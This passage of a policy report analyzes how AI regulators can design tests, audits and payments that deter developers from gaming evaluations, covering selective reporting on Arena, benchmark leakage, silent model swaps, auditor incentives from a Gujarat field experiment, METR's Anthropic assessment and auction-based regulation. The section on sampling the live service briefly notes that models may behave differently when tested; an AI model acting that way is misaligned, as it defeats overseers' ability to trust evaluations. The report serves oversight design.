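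The regulator can change this by making developers keep records, so that each audit also covers earlier years. If three audits cover each year in which a developer skips its reviews, a fine of $73 million for each such year is enough.

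## Making sure the evidence describes the model that is sold

Fees, pass marks and licenses deter non-compliant developers only if the test results are a fair sample of how the service behaves for its customers. The deterrence condition, E_P[π(Z)] ≤ C, limits what a developer can expect to earn when the evidence Z comes from its true type P. If the developer can make the results come from a better distribution P′, it expects to earn E_P′[π(Z)], which can be as high as the full prize R.

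Singh and colleagues define a type broadly enough to cover a service that routes each request to one of several models, so the evidence has to come from the whole service. A regulator that tests one model on its own learns little about a service that sends most requests to a different model.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose the entry cost is $1 million, the prize is $20 million and a non-compliant model passes 5% of the time. With one attempt, the developer at best breaks even on average. If it can try 20 times and report only the best result, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The next table assumes each attempt uses fresh questions and the developer stops once it passes.

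| Attempts allowed | Chance of passing at least once | Expected profit, one charge for all attempts | Expected profit, $1 million per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | 23% | $3.5 million | $0 |
| 20 | 64% | $11.8 million | $0 |
| 50 | 92% | $17.5 million | $0 |

Charging $1 million for every attempt restores deterrence because a non-compliant model has only a 5% chance of winning an approval worth $20 million, so the expected return on each attempt is no more than the charge. A compliant model that passes 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts on average, so its developer pays little extra. But the charge doesn't deter developers that wrongly believe their models comply. They will keep paying, and a non-compliant model has a 64% chance of being approved within 20 attempts.

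To limit these mistakes, the regulator has to count failed attempts too. If every attempt tests the same model, the regulator can combine the results in one running score, which also keeps the developer from gaining by stopping at a lucky moment. If the attempts test different versions, the regulator can divide the best e-value by the number of versions tested. The best of k e-values is never more than their sum, which averages at most k if all k versions are non-compliant, so dividing by k keeps the average at or below 1.

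This correction requires little extra testing. With 20 versions, the best one needs a score of 400 instead of 20. Under the betting license described earlier, a medical chatbot that gets 97% of questions right, where the required minimum is 90%, typically reaches 20 after about 82 questions and 400 after about 160.

The regulator can apply the correction only if it knows the number of attempts. It can require developers to register each test before it begins, stating the version, the number of questions and the pass mark. It can then count any registered test without a reported result as a failure. Developers can still run practice tests in private, but this is harmless if the official test uses new questions, because a version that was lucky in practice is no more likely to be lucky on the official test.

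### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A dispute over a public leaderboard shows how much selective reporting can matter. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the site uses the votes to score each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

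The researchers then tried the strategy themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but selective reporting exploits ordinary noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, and a short calculation suggests that the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

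Arena has a better argument about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates private testing and reports a gain of 50 points in one part of the paper and 100 in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. Some of the gain from testing many versions is also real, since a company may find a version that users prefer.

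*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena publish every score, forbid companies from withdrawing scores, and cap the number of private versions tested at once, for example at three. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets companies test several versions and see the results privately, but it marks a score from before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it begins.

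New votes remove the luck in the original score, but a company gets most of its publicity at launch, while the score is still preliminary. A regulator that copies this approach should therefore collect the new evidence before it allows wide release.

### Concealed results

A developer can also run tests nobody asked for and show the regulator only the good results. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, analyze this problem with a model inspired by liver transplants, in which hospitals quickly report test results that raise a patient's priority and delay those that lower it.

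In AI terms, a model either complies or doesn't at each of two dates, and its status may change in between, for instance because the developer updates the model. The regulator must approve or refuse the model at the second date and wants to approve it only if it complies. The developer always wants approval. It can pay for a test at either date, and it sometimes learns the model's status without one. It can hide a result but can't forge one, so when it reports nothing, the regulator can't tell whether it is hiding a result or has nothing to report.

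If developers were honest and tests moderately expensive, the regulator would do best to request no test at the first date and to request one at the second only if it had received no result. A developer can exploit this rule by testing early without being asked, then reporting the result only if it is good. Reporting a good result lets the developer avoid a second test, even though the model may have stopped complying since the first.

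Under the optimal rule, the regulator requests a second test after a good report or no report, but not after a bad one. It then approves the model only if the developer shows a good result from the second date. The developer has no reason to pay for an early good result, because that no longer spares it the second test. It also gains nothing by hiding a bad result, because it would then face a second test that its model would probably fail.

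The next table applies the model to an invented case. The AI model has an 80% chance of complying at the first date and an 80% chance of keeping the same status until the second. At each date, a developer that doesn't test has a 50% chance of learning the status anyway. A test costs the developer 12% of the value of approval and the regulator 12.5% of the value of a correct decision.

| Rule | Correct decisions | Average number of tests |
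|---|---|---|
| Second test only if there is no report, honest developer | 95% | 0.5 |
| Same rule, developer exploits it | 82% | 1 |
| Second test after a good report or no report | 99% | 0.9 |

Under this rule, the regulator asks for more evidence after a good result and accepts a bad one as it stands, the opposite of what a regulator might naturally do. The rule suits renewals of approval, where a developer may want to rely on an old favorable test. But if tests are expensive enough for both sides, Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez find that the regulator should approve after an early good report and accept some mistakes. Their model also has no fees or fines, which would give an AI regulator other ways to discourage concealment.

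### Questions the model has already seen

A model may pass a test because the test was in its training data. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped select them. The problems and their solutions are public, and AI companies train on the same kind of public code.

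OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the test. All three models it examined, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59% of them. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct answers, for example because they required a function name that the problem never mentioned.

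These two faults make each other worse. A capable model that has never seen the problem can't guess the function name, but one that has memorized the solution can supply it, so the test favors models that were exposed to the answers.

Leaking only some of the test questions can defeat deterrence. Suppose the medical chatbot has to get fewer than 10% of questions wrong, and the regulator approves it if it makes at most four mistakes on 100 questions. The chatbot's true error rate is 15%, but it answers every leaked question correctly. The entry cost is again $1 million and the prize $20 million.

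| Leaked questions out of 100 | Chance of passing | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | $0.01 million |
| 25 | 0.8% | $0.2 million |
| 50 | 11% | $2.2 million |
| 75 | 68% | $13.6 million |

The remedy is to write new questions and keep them secret, which is expensive. To select the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates (about 5,100 reviews), and many faults still got through. The later audit needed at least six engineers for each problem. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but five months later OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. At $1,000 per question, a new 5,400-question test of the kind discussed earlier would cost $5.4 million for each applicant.

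A regulator could lower the cost by keeping a large secret pool of questions and drawing a different random sample for each applicant. But if the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can record every question the regulator sends. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that companies that serve their own models on Arena can collect every question users send to those models. The regulator therefore has to retire questions after one use or run the model on computers it controls.

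Training on questions similar to those in a test can also raise a model's score. In an experiment in the same study, a model trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, compared with 23.5% for one trained without any. Arena objects that this test has a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the data would help on Arena itself. The result is still a reason not to publish many retired questions of exactly the same type as the secret ones.

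The regulator can check for leaks by mixing old and new questions of equal difficulty. If a model gets 95% of 400 old questions right but only 85% of 400 new ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and only the new questions should count. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a similar standard for public rankings, which would publish their leak checks and a second score for any cleaner subset of the test.

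### Changes after approval

Even a perfect test describes only the version of the model that was tested. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the experiment over 13 months. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later, a version of GPT-4.1 that OpenAI offers under a fixed, dated name. On average, it gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders in the first test, but only €13,000 more in the second.

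Replacement models also favored these founders, but sometimes in a different way. An older DeepSeek model mainly offered them larger investments, while its successor mainly funded them more often. An auditor who measured only investment size would have missed most of the successor's bias.

Facchini could not establish why GPT-4.1 changed. The instructions were identical, but OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its computer systems a few times a year and that this can affect a model's answers. Facchini repeated each test at most once, and another model varied considerably within a single run, so some of the differences may reflect instability rather than lasting change. In either case, a single old test would be a poor guide to the model's current behavior.

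Developers don't promise to prevent such changes. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model, and notice periods for retiring models ranged from zero to six months. In both cases where the study could compare a promise with what happened, the company had promised six months' notice but gave three. In October 2026, Google began sending requests that named one Gemini model to a newer one.

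Facchini recommends auditing a model again whenever it changes and recording exactly which version produced each response. A regulator could require both for approval. But it shouldn't charge the full entry cost for every update, because developers would put off safety repairs. A short test would be enough for minor changes, and a replacement model would need a full one.

### Sampling from the live service

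Developers may not announce every change, so the regulator also needs to test the service that customers use. It can send questions at random times through ordinary accounts and keep a running score of the evidence that quality has fallen. Velasevic and colleagues design one that needs only the promised quality level, s₀. It works like the betting license in reverse: after each result s, the tester multiplies the score by

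1 + λ(s₀ − s)

where λ is again the stake, so the score rises when results are worse than promised. If the provider keeps its promise, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

Suppose a developer promises that its chatbot is 95% accurate, then secretly replaces it with a cheaper one that is right 85% of the time. With the best stake, each wrong answer triples the score and each right one cuts it by about 11%. The score typically reaches 20 after 43 questions. If the developer sends only one request in five to the cheaper model, overall accuracy falls to 93% and detection takes about 800 questions. Small or partial downgrades are therefore much harder to catch, and the regulator needs a large supply of new questions to detect them.

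Velasevic and colleagues also show how payment can discourage a provider from using a cheaper model than promised when the customer may leave at any time. A bonus for a perfect record fails if the customer leaves after the first mistake, because the provider then never collects the bonus and might as well use the cheaper model. When the customer knows how both models perform, the contract with the smallest maximum payment pays a fixed sum if the results so far are at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise.

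The payment has to be large when the models are hard to tell apart. For a customer who leaves after one task, it must be at least the provider's saving divided by the difference in success rates. In the earlier comparison of two Claude models, the provider saves 70% of the cost of running Opus and the success rates differ by 11 percentage points, so the payment would have to be at least 0.7/0.11, or about 6.4, times the cost of running Opus for one task. Customers may not have the bargaining power to get these terms. A regulator can instead use the running score to decide when to inspect a developer or suspend its approval.

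Sampling works only if the test accounts receive the same service as other accounts. Models may also behave differently when tested, so good results are weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of questions.

### What each kind of access can verify

With access to the model's weights or the developer's records, a regulator can learn some things that it can't learn from test results. Singh and colleagues conclude that a regulator that can only query a model can't enforce rules about its internal properties. Citing Casper and colleagues (2024), they add that private information gives developers considerable room to evade requirements. Regulators may respond by demanding the weights and details of training.

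| Access | What the regulator can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the live service | How the service answers the questions asked | Which model answered, and how the service treats other users |
| Weights on the regulator's computers | How a known version answers secret questions, and how it behaves after retraining | Whether customers get the same version, with the same filters and settings |
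| Documents and logs | What the developer says about training data, earlier tests and updates | Whether the records are true and complete |

Weights and live queries work best together. The regulator can test a stored copy of the model thoroughly with secret questions, then send a smaller number to the live service and check that the answers follow the same pattern. A large enough difference shows that the service has changed, though not necessarily for the worse.

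Holding the weights also makes the regulator a target for thieves. It is safer for the regulator to test the model on a secured machine at the developer's premises and keep only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that changes if they do. An inspector can later compute the fingerprint of the model in use and compare the two. A match shows that the inspector saw the tested model, but the regulator still needs live samples to check that customers' requests go to that model.

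Documents are sometimes the only evidence of a model's history, though they are the weakest evidence of its behavior. A regulator can't tell from querying a model or inspecting its weights that the developer ran 19 failed tests before the one it reported. Logs can reveal this if the developer has to keep them and expects random checks and a large enough fine for omissions. For tests that count toward approval, the regulator can run every attempt on its own system, which records failures automatically, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's logs. Whether results can be forged is a separate problem that depends on who runs the tests.

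## Choosing who runs the tests and who pays for them

The calculations so far assume that whoever runs a test reports the result honestly. Suppose instead that the tester reports a failed test as a pass with probability f. A non-compliant model's chance of approval then rises from α to

α + (1 − α)f

and deterrence requires this total to be at most C/R. For the medical chatbot, with an entry cost of $1 million and a prize of $20 million, the limit is 5%. Even a test that never made a mistake would stop deterring bad applicants if the tester falsified more than one failure in 20.

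The size of f depends largely on what the tester stands to gain. The next table compares four arrangements.

| Who runs the test | What the regulator learns | Who pays | Who gains from a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | What the developer chooses to report | The developer, at the lowest cost, since its staff know the model | The developer |
| An auditor the developer hires | What the developer shows the auditor and the auditor passes on | The developer, at a price set by competition | The developer, and the auditor, which keeps a client |
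| An auditor the regulator assigns | The auditor's report, plus repeat tests of a sample | A common fund, which covers the full cost of testing and the repeats | The developer, and the auditor only if it takes a bribe |
| A public body | Every result, including failures | Taxpayers or applicants | The developer; officials gain no money but may avoid a dispute |

Self-testing works only if the regulator can check the reports and fine the developer for false ones. Developers tend to resist testing by outsiders because it exposes trade secrets.

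If a common fund pays for testing, developers should still finance the fund, because a free application wouldn't deter anyone from applying. They shouldn't choose the auditor or negotiate its fee. If 50 developers apply, each audit costs $1 million and the regulator repeats a fifth of the audits, the fund needs $60 million, or $1.2 million per applicant.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the regulator.

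Auditors had to renew their certificate every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing a false report. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost about $800 to carry out at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

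- **Random assignment:** each plant had to use the auditor that the researchers assigned to it.
- **Central payment:** a common pool paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

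Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

| | Auditor hired by the plant | Assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
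| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of back-check readings exceeded it. The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely.

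Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned it to than at plants that had hired it. So better auditors volunteering for the new system doesn't explain the result.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had punished about 10% of the plants by having their water or electricity cut off.

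Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could offset the effect of higher pay with a bribe. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants rehire lenient auditors. An assigned auditor can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover its cost.

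### How much of this applies to AI

The Gujarat figures give a rough estimate of f. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were truly over the limit and auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as compliant, so a violation had about a 65% chance of passing. Under the new system, the chance was about 14%. Both estimates assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit. Suppose the chatbot's testers behaved the same way, with an α of 5%.

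| Tester | f | Chance that a non-compliant model is approved | Developer's expected profit | Bond needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0% | 5% | $0 | None |
| Like Gujarat's assigned auditors | 14% | 18% | $2.7 million | $3.3 million |
| Like Gujarat's hired auditors | 65% | 67% | $12.4 million | $37 million |

Even under the reformed system, a developer would still have a reason to gamble, though a moderate bond would remove it. The numbers are only illustrative, since AI auditors may be more or less honest than Gujarat's.

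The incentive to please a client surely carries over. Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 profit on each annual audit and expects five more years of work from a developer if it passes the developer's model. A false pass is then worth $1 million to the auditor. If the regulator repeats 20% of audits and an auditor caught filing a false report loses a license worth $3 million, the expected loss from lying is only $600,000. Assigning auditors at random removes the $1 million gain, so even occasional repeat audits are enough to deter lying, unless the developer offers a bribe.

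Bribery is a bigger danger in AI than it was in Gujarat because a false pass is worth much more. If a developer whose chatbot has failed can buy a false pass, and a 20% chance of a back-check is the only obstacle, the pass is worth $16 million on average. The combined penalties for the developer and the auditor must then be at least $80 million to make the bribe unprofitable for them jointly. If the regulator repeats half of all audits, $20 million is enough. A regulator should therefore repeat tests more often when a false pass is worth a lot, or have two auditors test the model without knowing about each other.

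Back-checks are in one way easier for AI than for pollution, because a second team can run the same questions on a stored copy of the same model. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two accurate readings can differ. But Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same standard methods, and many AI evaluations have no standard method. Two honest, competent teams may reach different conclusions about a dangerous capability. Paying auditors for accuracy would then mainly reward them for agreeing with the back-checkers.

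Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 such firms in the first year of the experiment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three organizations that evaluate the company's models or safety practices, and mentions early talks with several more. With so few auditors, one that loses a single developer's goodwill may lose much of its market, and a developer can easily find out which auditor it will get.

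Public testing avoids the problem of repeat business, but it isn't automatically better. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because the state regulator, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants, was seen as failing in its own inspections. An AI agency with too few experts would have the same trouble. A public agency may also refuse too many good models, since the public blames officials for a harmful approval and rarely hears about a wrongful refusal. One sensible compromise is for assigned auditors to do most of the testing and the public body to do the back-checks, which require a much smaller staff.

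### Regulatory markets

In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed going further and creating a regulatory market, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer has to hire one of these companies, which may have the power to demand audits, impose fines and revoke a developer's permission to operate. They hope the private regulators will compete to invent better and cheaper ways of detecting unsafe models, which a government agency might be slow to do.

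Private regulators may not invest in good detection, as *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows. In its model, a private regulator first decides whether to make this investment. AI companies see the regulator's choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Unsafe development is faster, so it helps a company win the race to market, but it risks a disaster. When society would prefer safety but companies left to themselves would take the risk, a good enough regulator can change their behavior because it slows down any unsafe company it catches.

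The government can't see directly whether a regulator has invested in detection, so it has to pay according to results. A bounty pays the regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The next table puts the model's main example in dollars. Detection costs $10 million, and the bounty or vigilant payment is $12 million. A regulator that has invested catches each unsafe company 60% of the time, while one that hasn't invested catches none.

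| How companies behave | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, doesn't invest | Vigilant payment, regulator invests | Vigilant payment, doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −$10 million | $0 | $2 million | $0 |
| Always safe | −$10 million | $0 | $2 million | $12 million |
| Always unsafe | −$2.8 million | $0 | −$5.7 million | $0 |

The first row matters most. If a regulator invests, companies see this and behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and collects no bounty, however large the bounty is. With the vigilant payment, a regulator that invests keeps its $12 million, and one that doesn't invest loses it when the companies take advantage.

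In general, if a regulator that doesn't invest still catches each unsafe company with probability p, the vigilant payment g has to satisfy

g > (cost of investing)/(1 − p²)

The square appears because the regulator oversees two competing companies and keeps the payment only if it catches both. g has to exceed $10 million if p is zero and $13.3 million if p is 50%.

The other rows show why the scheme works imperfectly. When companies are safe whatever the regulator does, a regulator earns more by saving the $10 million, so standards fall until some companies start taking risks again. Bova and colleagues simulate regulators and companies that imitate their more successful peers. Many, but not all, of the simulated regulators invest under vigilant payments, and almost none invest under bounties.

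Vigilant payments work only if the government can discover what the private regulators missed. Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. If it finds only a fraction v of missed violations, a lazy regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time, and with p at zero the condition becomes g > (cost of investing)/v. When the government finds one miss in four, the payment has to exceed $40 million instead of $10 million. A regulatory market therefore reduces the testing a government has to do, but the government still needs its own experts.

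Bova and colleagues also find that the detection rate can be too high. In their example, a rate well above 60% makes companies avoid even the risks that would benefit society. They make an exception for AI systems that could do great harm to outsiders, where they say governments should put safety first. They conclude that when the risks are uncertain, regulatory markets balance safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does.

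That comparison leaves out the problem that ruined the audits in Gujarat, because the model matches companies with regulators and companies can't search for the most lenient one. In a real regulatory market, developers would choose and pay their regulators, much as banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could prevent this by assigning regulators at random, but then regulators would have less reason to compete on price and quality. It could instead let developers choose from a list, and remove regulators from the list if their results don't hold up in back-checks.

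Bounties also give a regulator a reason to invent violations, which the model leaves out, because the regulator earns money only when it finds them. An agency that keeps the fines it imposes has the same incentive. The accuracy pay in Gujarat avoids the temptation to either invent or overlook violations, because it depends on agreement with a second measurement, not on whether the plant passed.

### Legal protection in return for oversight

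In a regulatory market, developers must join to get market access. In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in which the government authorizes private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers would have an incentive to join because certification protects them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

Unlike market access, protection from liability is worth most to the developers that cause the most harm. Suppose certification costs $5 million, and without it a careful developer would expect to pay $20 million in damages and a careless one $100 million. If the certifier passes careful developers 80% of the time and careless ones 10% of the time, the careful developer expects to gain $11 million by applying and the careless one $5 million. To keep the careless developer from applying, α, the chance that it passes, has to be 5% or less. If protection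 were worth $20 million to both, α could be as high as 25%.

The main objection is that certifiers would compete by being lenient. In the example, a certifier that passed careless developers half the time would be worth $40 million more to the careless developer than one that passed them 10% of the time, and the developer would gladly pay extra for the lenient one. The public would be worse off than with no scheme, since people harmed by a customer's misuse could no longer sue the developer.

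The government could respond by revoking a lenient certifier's license and, with it, the legal protection of every developer it had certified. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid lenient certifiers, but the threat may not be credible if one certifier has certified most of the industry. The objection is also weaker for catastrophic harms than for ordinary ones, because lawsuits already do little to deter a developer that can't pay for a catastrophe. Even so, a regulator would be wise to assign certifiers to developers, or at least back-check the certifiers often, before giving up liability in exchange for certification.

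### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The AI industry's most ambitious outside assessment so far fits none of the four arrangements exactly. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic chose METR and controlled its access but did not pay it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. METR had recently raised about $71 million in commitments, according to its *Updates* page, so it didn't need a fee.

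The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, including scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

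Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A composite of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of it gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

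Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It removed intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, among other material. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public now has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

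The redactions matter because METR and Anthropic disagreed about a borderline estimate. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

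METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without access to the private report, an outsider could not have known how close the estimate was. In May, METR had also found that the previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

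These disagreements are evidence that METR was not simply trying to please Anthropic. However, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't be a real check on the company because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given. The assessment came out after Gyges wrote this in September, and it supports part of the concern. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

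Developers can influence a nonprofit evaluator like METR by controlling access to their data, much as firms in Gujarat influenced their auditors by paying them. Even if the evaluator doesn't need a developer's money, the developer can invite a more agreeable evaluator next time. Paying evaluators from an independent source therefore solves only part of the problem if developers still choose them.

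The terms have improved somewhat. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Anthropic has also begun to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, and says that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially.

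A regulator could keep the benefits of this arrangement and fix its main weakness by requiring access to the unredacted assessment. Anthropic says material was redacted because rivals might learn from it, but that does not justify withholding it from an agency that keeps it secret and secure. The agency could then ask a second evaluator, which the developer did not choose, to repeat the most important estimates from the same data.

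## Regulating several developers at once

So far, this report has covered one developer at a time. In practice, a developer's results may depend on other developers, who compete for the same customers, give the regulator a standard of comparison, or supply the model inside its product.

The value of an approval depends on how many rivals are also approved. Suppose the market for medical chatbots is worth $20 million and applying costs $1 million. If four approved developers share the market equally, each approval is worth $5 million and α can be as high as 20%. If three of them fail the test, the remaining approval is worth $20 million and α can be at most 5%. The regulator should therefore set the pass mark based on the most an approval could be worth to a developer, including if its rivals fail.

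Rivalry can also make developers less careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI companies. Whenever capabilities get ahead of safety, they risk a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities possibly can, both companies in the model still race under some conditions. Faster safety research therefore doesn't guarantee that companies will slow down voluntarily.

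### Comparing developers

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed that the price a regulated firm receives should depend on the costs of identical firms. A firm then can't raise its price by letting its own costs rise, and it keeps whatever it saves. An AI regulator could similarly check a developer's claims about costs against those of other developers. If nine developers report that a safeguard costs $2 million a year and a tenth reports $10 million, the regulator has good reason to doubt the tenth. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* finds that comparing firms with correlated private information also removes the ratchet effect, in which firms hold back because good results bring tougher terms.

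Developers may collude if the regulator judges them against one another, and the danger is greater when an industry has only a few leading developers. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) finds that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. A comparison shows only which models are better than others, so the regulator still needs a fixed minimum standard in case none of them complies.

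### An auction for extra compliance

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) combines a fixed compliance threshold with a contest. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model compliant, then submits the model. The regulator rejects models below the threshold and pairs the others at random. The more compliant model in each pair wins a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster review. This is an all-pay auction, since losers can't recover what they spent.

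Let p be the cost of reaching the threshold, b what the developer spends, v_d the value of releasing the model and v the value of the premium. The developer's payoff is

- −b if b is below p,
- v_d − b if the model passes but loses the comparison,
- v_d + v − b if it passes and wins.

Without a premium, a developer that applies spends exactly p. Spending exactly p is no longer an equilibrium with a premium, because a developer whose rivals all did so could win for certain by spending slightly more.

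To find the equilibrium, suppose a developer that values the premium at v spends β(v), where β rises with v. Let F(v) be the probability that a rival values the premium at less than v, and f the corresponding density. A developer that spends β(x) wins with probability F(x), so it chooses x to maximize vF(x) − β(x). For x = v to be the best choice, β′(v) must equal v f(v). A developer that places no value on the premium spends p, so

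β(v) = p + ∫₀ᵛ z f(z) dz

This is more than p for every developer that wants the premium.

Suppose reaching the threshold costs $50 million and developers value the premium at anywhere from zero to $20 million, with all values equally likely. The formula becomes 50 + v²/40. A developer that values the premium at $10 million spends $52.5 million and wins half the time, for an average gain of $2.5 million. If it spent as much as a developer that values the premium at $15 million, it would win 75% of the time but gain only $1.9 million on average.

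The average developer spends $3.3 million more on compliance than the threshold requires, which is about half of the average premium's value of $6.7 million. The regulator could get the same average spending for free by raising the threshold, but this would drive out developers that can barely afford to meet the current one.

### Where the reported gains come from

Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises compliance, which here means spending, by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%. They calculated both figures using assumed distributions of what developers stand to gain, and no companies took part.

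The increase in spending depends heavily on how much it costs to meet the threshold. The next table applies the paper's formula to the case where all total values between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the premium makes up at most half of the total.

| Cost of reaching the threshold | Average extra spending, as a share of that cost |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% |
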